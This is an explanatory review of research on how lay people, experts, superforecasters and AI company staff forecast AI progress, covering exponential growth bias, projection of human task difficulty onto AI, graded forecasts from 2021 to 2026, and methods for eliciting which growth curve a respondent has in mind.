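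Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, it was 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle explains the difference by saying that people dislike the idea of machines overtaking humans but don't mind if they overtake chimpanzees. But chimpanzees are also a lower bar, so it is easier to believe that machines could far surpass them. The statements also varied between participants, because each depended on the participant's own choices. "Rejected" is too strong a word for the human group's response, since both of its averages were above the midpoint of 4.

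The fifth study, with 639 people, kept the forecasts the same and changed the consequences attached to them. One group read that by 2060 computers or robots would be capable of most tasks that humans can complete today. A second group also read that this would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and a third group read the forecast with the claim that it would create mass unemployment. Three other forecasts followed the same pattern. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones.

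This is the best of Meikle's evidence for motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers, but the added consequences were not equally likely. One forecast was that all cars on the road would drive themselves by 2040. The pleasant version added that people could sleep or watch films on the way, which follows almost automatically. The unpleasant version added that humans would no longer be permitted to drive, which would probably take a new law. Someone who believed the forecast but doubted the law could disagree with the whole statement without any wishful thinking. Still, a pleasant addition should also have lowered agreement at least slightly, because it is one more claim that could be wrong. It didn't, which suggests that people are less critical of additions they like.

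The sixth study tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. The 909 participants were told that computers or robots would help with, or replace humans in, 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and that this number would then rise each year by 50,000, 10% or 50%. They spent three minutes writing about the good or bad sides of such a world. They then rated a statement that machines would help with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, or a statement that machines would replace humans in essentially all jobs and bring poverty. The date by which this would happen depended on the growth rate.

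Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant future and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. It also fell as growth got faster, from 3.99 to 3.76 to 3.63. Meikle had predicted that fast growth would lower agreement most when the outcome was unpleasant, but found no such significant effect (p = 0.28). He suggested the sample might have been too small.

The dates make the growth-rate result hard to interpret. Machines reached all jobs by 4516 in the slow version and by 2101 in the 10% version. People may doubt that something so large will happen within their lifetimes, whatever curve they have in mind. The fast version also gave the wrong date, 2055. At 50% growth a year, 50,000 jobs pass 125 million in 2038, so people in that group were not judging what the growth they had read about really implied.

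In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner returned to the subject in 2024 with two experiments on several hundred Americans. One sample question asked people to imagine that AI would be as intelligent as humans in 20 years, and to say how positive they felt about that future. According to an April 2024 University of Kansas news release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, people underestimated AI because of exponential growth bias, and they rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding resembles the fourth study's result. The release doesn't give the size of either effect.

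The release illustrates how poor intuition is with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and it values the penny at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct sum is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. Someone probably wrote "billion" instead of "quadrillion", but the mistake makes the example much less dramatic than it should be.

Research on AI in public services supports the idea that people's feelings about AI affect how they reason about it. In two experiments with German citizens, *Motivated Reasoning about Artificial Intelligence in Public Policy* found that attitudes towards AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas it examined, while views on regulation did so only in some cases. These experiments don't show that dislike of AI makes people forecast slower progress.

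People do accept some unwelcome forecasts about AI. Meikle cites a Gallup poll in which about three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, and nearly as many expected it to cause a net loss of jobs. Most of them thought their own jobs were safe. He reads this as motivated reasoning, and it may be, but most people can be right that their own jobs are safe even if the total number of jobs falls.

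### Expecting machines to fail where people fail

People who follow the news can also be wrong about the present, because they have to guess how AI does on tasks they haven't seen it try. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, propose that people make this guess as they would for another person. They think of the machine as having a certain ability and of each task as having a certain difficulty, and they judge the difficulty largely by how hard the task is for humans:

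perceived difficulty = λ·(difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ)·(difficulty for AI)

Here λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, people correctly judge how difficult tasks are for the machine, and when λ is 1, they assume tasks are as difficult for the machine as for themselves.

Under this model, solving a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. After seeing one result, an observer should revise the odds as follows.

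| Result | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 14% |
| Fails a hard task | 31% |
| Solves an easy task | 58% |
| Solves a hard task | 86% |

This reasoning is sensible for a pupil in a maths class, but it misleads if the machine's failures are unrelated to what humans find hard.

To test it, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international series of school maths tests. They used 18,360 answers from 1,342 adults to measure how hard each question was. The adults got about 95% of answers right on the easiest tenth of the questions and about 21% on the hardest tenth. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults, and was no more likely to fail on the questions that people found hard.

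Most of these adults had answered the questions as part of a second experiment, in which the researchers also paid them for accurate predictions. Of these, 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and 911 predicted ChatGPT's. The second group expected ChatGPT to get about 80% right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected its accuracy to fall as the questions got harder, about half as steeply as for human test-takers, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

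Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while the other group's predictions explained 39% of the variation in people's results. The low first figure doesn't necessarily mean large errors. Someone who predicted 82% for every question would have explained none of the variation, but would have had a smaller average error than people who lowered their estimates for hard questions.

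Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one question and then revised their prediction for another. As in the table above, a failure lowered their expectations more if the question was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard. The difference between easy and hard questions was larger for successes. People who predicted human answers revised their predictions in much the same way.

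Dreyfuss and Raux model how this could affect a firm deciding whether to use AI for an easy task, a hard one or both. If the firm thinks AI is clearly better than its workers at one task, it infers that AI has high ability and expects it to be better at the other too. The firm never settles on using AI for only one task, even when that would be most profitable. As AI improves, the firm adopts it too late and then uses it too widely. This result is theoretical, and the experiment didn't observe any firms.

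They don't call projection irrational, because how hard a task is for people is a natural first guess at how hard it will be for a new machine. Sometimes the guess is good, as on METR's software tasks, where AI systems fail more often on those that take a skilled person longer. But in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. If a model got every question on a maths test right, there would be no pattern of failures to misjudge, and anyone who expected it to struggle with the hardest questions would underestimate it.

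Projection might explain some of the answers in Meikle's first study. Identifying cancers takes a person years of training, and participants gave it the latest date of the four feats computers had already achieved. But projection can't easily explain why they put all four in the future, since Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were right about ChatGPT on average. Many of those participants had probably used ChatGPT by 2023, but few of Meikle's had played poker against Libratus.

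Later experiments found related errors with a newer model and in everyday use. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose when acting on behalf of a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to the choices of human participants than to GPT-4o's. People therefore project human traits onto a machine's preferences as well as its abilities. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of using AI for simple jobs such as arithmetic and spell-checking. This fits the overconfidence on easy maths questions, though a tool can give the right answer and still save no time.

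### From one answer to the next task

Maths questions can be ranked from easy to hard, but much of what people ask of AI can't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across very different tasks. When people see a model's answer to one question, they form a belief about whether it will get another question right. The paper calls the rule they follow in doing so the human generalization function.

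Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles, and collected 18,972 of these judgments. They didn't name the models, so a product's reputation couldn't affect the estimates.

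In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those over seven rounds. In a final set of 492 pairs, 43% changed the majority's belief, a far higher share than random pairs would have produced. BERT predicted the changes better than larger and newer models did. This suggests that people's generalisations follow regular patterns, even if those patterns don't match what the models can do.

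A better model can be worse to use if people misjudge what it can do. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The same user sees the second model handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus, and trusts it with all three subjects. If the questions are split evenly among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer every question the first model can and many more.

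Vafa and colleagues combined their record of human judgments with the actual performance of several models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes were serious, the larger models, including GPT-4, could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers had made people too confident. The researchers calculated these choices from people's stated beliefs and didn't observe anyone relying on a model for high-stakes decisions.

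An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' pilot, where seeing the answer to one question didn't change people's estimates for the other in most random pairs. If people expected such high correlation, one good answer should have raised their estimates for nearly every other question. Perhaps people already have a firm idea of how good AI is in general, and a single answer isn't enough to change it. They may also rate AI too highly, since the 2023 experiment found that people overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own.

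People who generalise in this way could easily hear about one of AI's successes and still be wrong about the others. A report that a program has beaten poker professionals may change what they believe about card games but not about medicine or law. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more evidence, but mostly about the kinds of question they choose to ask it.

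## How forecasts of AI by the public and by experts have turned out

Meikle compared lay people's dates for human-level AI with experts' dates, but nobody yet knows which were closer. Forecasts for a year or two ahead are easier to judge, and the dates for many have now passed. The largest current collection comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), Murphy and colleagues' monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

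Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He judged that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

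### LEAP's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
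| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast looks like the worst miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

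The test had only 15 problems, as a comment under the institute's post points out, so the jump in scores may not represent five years of progress in a few weeks. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, three different ones in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and a lucky result is more likely when the record is the best score among many models. But a score of 53%, or eight problems, is hard to explain by luck. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, though 15 problems are too few to show precisely by how much.

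One problem in 15 is about 7%, so the median expert predicted that the record would double in a year.

On METR's measure, the longest published time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the panel answered in spring 2026. Todd counts three hours as reached in April, presumably because he includes Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May. If so, the public's median forecast for December was out of date almost as soon as they gave it, because the published results they started from did not yet include the newest model. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

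The forecast for AI at work was also too low because of its starting point. Respondents started from the 2% estimate for late 2024, which economists later raised to about 4.1%. Someone who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 was therefore expecting use to double. If the outcome of 5.7% belongs to the revised series, as its size suggests, use grew by only about 40%, so the typical forecaster overestimated growth even though the forecast itself was too low.

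### A contest with better results

One group of forecasters predicted AI test results well over a full year. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later compared their answers with the results. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was far more confident of rapid progress than most experts, let alone most of the public.

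| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

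(RE-Bench is not a percentage. A score of 1 is the level of a human expert.)

Two of the five medians were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The written reasons show where people went wrong. On Cybench, some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in a sensitive field. On SWE-Bench Verified, some expected nearly 90% because they thought scores usually rise fast once they enter the steep part of an S-curve. An S-curve was a reasonable model, but the scores levelled off earlier than they expected.

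A few forecasters made a different mistake on RE-Bench by predicting scores above its maximum of about 1.82, which is the average of the limits on its seven tasks. They may have disagreed about the limits, but Epoch AI suspects they never considered them.

The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. The survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their current rate of revenue scaled up to a year) at $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. But the $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI data from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion.

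Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, the product of two errors. The true starting point was 1.36 times the one in the survey, and revenue then grew 4.75-fold rather than the 3.4-fold the forecast implied, a further factor of 1.4. The outdated starting point therefore contributed almost as much to the error as the underestimate of growth.

Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI compares this to a criticism it often hears from economists, that technologists overestimate how much their technology matters.

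Respondents who expected machines to surpass workers at everything by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, reports the results of three staff members who agreed to be named. They came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and each did worst on a test where he had predicted too much progress.

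People who expect human-level AI to arrive late can still expect high test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. He and an *AI 2027* co-author disagree mainly about how relevant the tests are to human-level AI, and much less about how quickly scores will rise.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

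Some earlier forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on several AI tests, and he checked the first set a year later. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the best score had been about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. Their forecast for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But progress was slower than they had forecast on a test of whether programs can cope with deliberately misleading images.

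The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a larger comparison of groups, in which 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

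AI was an exception to this equality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
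| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters became known for their forecasts on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to assume that a government will stay in power or a border won't move. Perhaps they brought the same caution to AI, where it made them less accurate, although nobody has tested this explanation on these forecasts.

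Superforecasters have since expected faster progress than experts on some questions. In the 2026 survey, they expected METR's horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. It is too early to check any of these forecasts.

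Superforecasters were also the most optimistic of LEAP's groups about AI in their own line of work, forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems and people on the same forecasting questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on it by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to calling that view "bullish". AI had probably matched the superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so the 2028 forecast for beating them now looks late.

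In March 2026 a slight majority of American adults told pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This agrees with Todd's ranking, but few of them will have written down what they expected, so they may have answered from a general impression that AI is moving quickly.

The groups' forecasts usually differ much less from one another than from the outcome. In LEAP's round on AI research, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The questions are also far from independent, because a single faster trend since 2024 could make dozens of forecasts about programming, mathematics and revenue too low at once. Ten such misses are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten misses in unrelated fields.

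### The forecast of 2054

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these. The researchers' median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. He writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

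The researchers had given it a 50% chance of happening by 2054. If the chance is the same every year, that works out to about 4% by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, so this result alone counts against the forecast but doesn't prove that it was unreasonable in 2024.

On the same assumption, the researchers' median gives a chance of about 7% by the end of 2027. Todd, who had publicly argued that AI might reach human level by 2030, also gave 7%. LEAP's experts put the chance at 60% by 2040, on a question that also counted substantial help from AI. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected the breakthroughs. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

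FrontierMath scores are better evidence because they can show how far off a forecast was, as well as whether an event happened. In his LEAP forecasts, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. He had been more optimistic than most of LEAP's experts, only 23% of whom expected AI to get close to the test's maximum by the end of 2030.

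He had another reason to doubt that AI would solve a famous open problem. He thought there might be a large gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and work that requires a new idea. This view concerns what a test measures and doesn't depend on neglecting compounding, so someone could hold it and still predict every future test score correctly.

### Predictions that came too early

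For much of the history of AI, prominent forecasters expected advances sooner than they came. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997.

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third were for a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. The predictions don't seem to have been extrapolated from a growth curve. Forecasters may choose "in about 20 years" because it is far enough away to allow for breakthroughs and close enough to interest an audience.

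Those early forecasters had no long series of test results to extrapolate from. Forecasters in the 2020s have one, and they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, so the earlier overestimates aren't a reason to dismiss the recent underestimates. They do show that people don't always underestimate progress. If research stalled for a decade, people who expected the recent pace to continue would predict too much.

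Company leaders still make predictions that fail for this reason. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, four of them as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, came true. Because the site selects prominent predictions, its 20% success rate tells us little about leaders' forecasts in general.

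Todd judges the leaders less harshly. He suggests that when they promised something in six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done fairly well. That listener would still have been closer to the truth than most of LEAP's forecasters. *AI 2027* has also run slightly ahead of events. Its authors estimate that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario, but the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

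Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on economic output and employment by now, and it has had none. But a correct economic forecast doesn't show that the forecaster was right about how quickly AI would improve. Suppose one person expected AI to improve slowly and therefore to change little, and another expected it to improve quickly but thought firms would take years to reorganise. Both would have predicted no large economic effects by 2026, but only the second would have been right about AI's progress.

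AI revenue, which measures what people will pay for, has grown faster than nearly everyone predicted. Spending on AI may show up in companies' accounts long before it changes the statistics for a whole economy.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Most of these comparisons don't show whether the two groups disagree about the present or about how things will develop from here. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *The AI expectations gap*, putting largely the same questions to US adults and to the staff of Anthropic, where the study originated. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments. Park (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed summary in Korean.

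Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The question was about what is technically possible, whether or not any firm would use it. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff.

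The two groups also had different expectations for their own jobs. On average, employed adults thought AI would be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their working hours by 2030, while the staff said 75%. More than half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their present work, compared with 5% of US workers.

The two groups agreed about today and disagreed about 2030, so the natural reading is that they extend the present differently. Ignorance of current AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The groups also reasoned about unemployment in nearly the same way, which fits this reading. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

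But agreement about which tasks AI can do is only a rough measure of whether people share a starting point. Two people can both say that AI can't yet make a Nobel-level discovery, one because she thinks it is hopeless at science and the other because she thinks it is almost able to make one. Even if they expected the same rate of improvement, they would give very different forecasts for 2030.

There are signs of such a difference. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the public said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with its help, compared with 59% of the staff. The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median member of the public implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee implied 17.1%. Park reports that beliefs about time saved contributed most to this gap, and those beliefs presumably owe something to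 what people see AI do for them now. (Even 5.4% is about twice the growth rate Americans are used to, so the public can't be said to expect business as usual.)

Anthropic's employees see more AI use than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who expects AI to take over most of her tasks may be extrapolating from what has already happened to her colleagues' work. Someone who works in a hospital or a shop hasn't seen this happen.

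The staff are also a selected group, because people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and people who stop believing it are more likely to leave. The staff's income depends on the technology's success, and they work among colleagues who share the belief. So the survey can't show that working closely with AI gives people a better idea of its future, or even that it causes them to expect more. To test for that effect, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and some time afterwards.

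The method also differed between the groups, but not by enough to matter much. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. If 21% answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, and all of them are counted as not expecting such a discovery, the public's figure falls from 39% to about 31%, which widens the gap. Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in the second half of September, and 44% expected such a discovery by 2030.

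Nobody knows yet which group is right about 2030. The staff's answers resemble those of company leaders, whose forecasts Todd found slightly too fast, while the public's forecasts on LEAP have been too slow. This suggests that the outcome will fall between the two groups' answers, probably closer to the staff's if the pace since 2024 continues.

### From a low forecast back to a curve

Forecasters can guess too low without picturing progress as a straight line, as Todd's explanation of his own mistakes shows. In early 2025 he knew that AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, but not whether this would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low when the new one continued.

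Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months under the old trend and every three and a half months under the new one. After 14 months, it would be four times as long under the old trend and 16 times as long under the new one. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely and reports the average will predict a horizon ten times as long. If the faster trend continues, this forecast will be far too low, even though the forecaster accounted for exponential growth in both cases. It may still have been the best forecast available, since nobody could know in advance which trend would hold.

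Todd's other mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains in scores as equal progress. He later realized that going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, which is nearly true in log-odds. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in the first year, someone who adds two points a year would expect 12% by the end of the fifth year, while equal yearly steps in log-odds would give 42%.

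This second mistake matters most near the bottom of the scale, and FrontierMath scores were no longer there by the end of 2025, when the best score had risen from 24% to 40.7% in a year. Adding the same number of points again gives 57% for the end of 2026, and adding the same log-odds gives 60%. Both are far below the 94% that AI reached by September. Measuring the trend from 2%, the best score just before o3, gives 79% in points and 96% in log-odds. The choice of starting point made more difference here than using log-odds instead of points.

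Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were better afterwards. His diagnosis is plausible, but it is one forecaster's account, given after the fact, of his reasoning on a handful of questions. We can't infer from it how common either mistake is among the public.

People with quite different ideas about progress can also make the same low forecast. For example, four people might all forecast that the best score on a test will rise from 20% today to 32% in two years.

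| Idea behind the forecast | Reasoning | Score after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 points more each year | 50% |
| Exponential | 26.5% more each year | 65% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | The same gain in log-odds each year | 55% |
| Step change | 15% chance of a jump to 100% within two years, otherwise no change | 20% or 100% |

The person who expects a jump gets an average of 32% from an 85% chance of 20% and a 15% chance of 100%. If the result after two years is 60%, all four people were equally wrong, so the error doesn't help tell them apart. A fifth person might have chosen 32% because the test sounded difficult.

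In a second forecast, the same LEAP experts expected the record on LiveCodeBench Pro to double from about 7% to 14% in a year, and then to take four more years to reach 33%. The first step alone is consistent with expecting rapid exponential growth, but the two together suggest growth that slows soon after it starts, unless the median forecasts for 2026 and 2030 came from different experts.

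## How to find out which curve a person has in mind

If four people all forecast a score of 32%, a researcher can't tell from that forecast alone which curve each has in mind. Asking only for a date has the same problem. Suppose an index stands at 10 and three people say it will reach 100 in year 5. One expects a gain of 18 points a year, another expects growth of 58% a year, and the last expects no change until a jump in year 5. Their forecasts for year 3 would be 64, 40 and 10. A yes-or-no question provides even less information. If a researcher asks whether the index will pass 90 by year 6, all three will say yes, as will someone who expects it to pass 90 next week.

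Determining each unknown number in a formula takes at least one answer. If the starting level is known, a straight line and an exponential have one unknown each, an S-curve and a step have two each, and a thresholded S-curve has three. A researcher therefore needs at least four answers from each person to check all of these shapes, because three are needed to fit the thresholded S-curve and a fourth to test the fit. Rough answers would require many more.

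### Ways of asking

One remedy is to ask for forecasts for several years. A researcher can also ask when the index will reach each of several levels. For the index that goes from 10 to 20 in its first year, the answers would look like this.

| Shape in mind | Reaches 20 | Reaches 40 | Reaches 80 | Reaches 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 15 |
| Exponential | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
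| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | Year 1 | Year 2.2 | Year 4.4 | Never |
| Step to 160 in year 6 | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 |

A person who expects a jump names the same year for index levels of 40, 80 and 160, which nobody who expects gradual growth would do. But the list of levels also gives respondents a hint, since someone who had never imagined an index of 160 learns that the researcher considers it worth asking about. A row of boxes for successive years can also influence answers, because it makes it easy to add the same amount to the last answer each time, so some of the straight lines may come from the form. Asking about the years in random order, one to a page, would reduce this problem, though the answers would probably be noisier.

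Drawing a curve lets people show a plateau or a jump that no question mentioned, but the chart can distort their answers. Someone who expects the index to reach 160 can't draw that on a chart that stops at 100, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth, whether or not the respondent knows it. Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people extend rising curves less well on graphs than in tables, so a person's drawing may imply slower growth than their numbers.

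Choosing among ready-made curves takes seconds and requires no arithmetic, but it is also the method most likely to give respondents an idea they didn't already have. A person may recognise the S-curve from a business course and pick it without having used it to make a forecast. The curves should at least start and end at the same points, because otherwise an optimist may choose the highest one.

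Asking people to divide 100% among ranges of scores is especially useful for detecting a step. Of the four people who all forecast 32%, the one who expects a jump would put 85% near the present score of 20%, 15% at the top and nothing in between, while the others would put most of their probability around 32%. Here too the question's format can influence the answer, since people may spread some probability over every range they see.

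Finally, a researcher can show people a new figure and ask them to forecast again, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with ChatGPT's answers to maths questions. Suppose the index is still at 20 in year 2. Someone waiting for a jump has no reason to change their forecast. Someone who believes in an S-curve may decide that the ceiling is close, and someone who expects a straight line will probably make the line less steep. Unlike first forecasts, these revisions show what people hold fixed and what they are willing to adjust. But respondents may change their forecasts more readily than they normally would, because they may assume the researcher had a reason for showing the new figure.

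### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about the probability of an event, such as the arrival of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and used two versions of the question. In the fixed-probability version, respondents named the years by which the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years.

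The two versions are logically equivalent, so anyone who names 2050 as the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening should answer 50% when asked about 2050. But the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

The effect also appeared in later surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the fixed-probability version produced timelines 57% shorter than the other version did. In a model that also included the respondents' personal characteristics, the wording was the only significant predictor of their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the 50% date was 17 years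 away in the fixed-probability version and 34 years away in the other.

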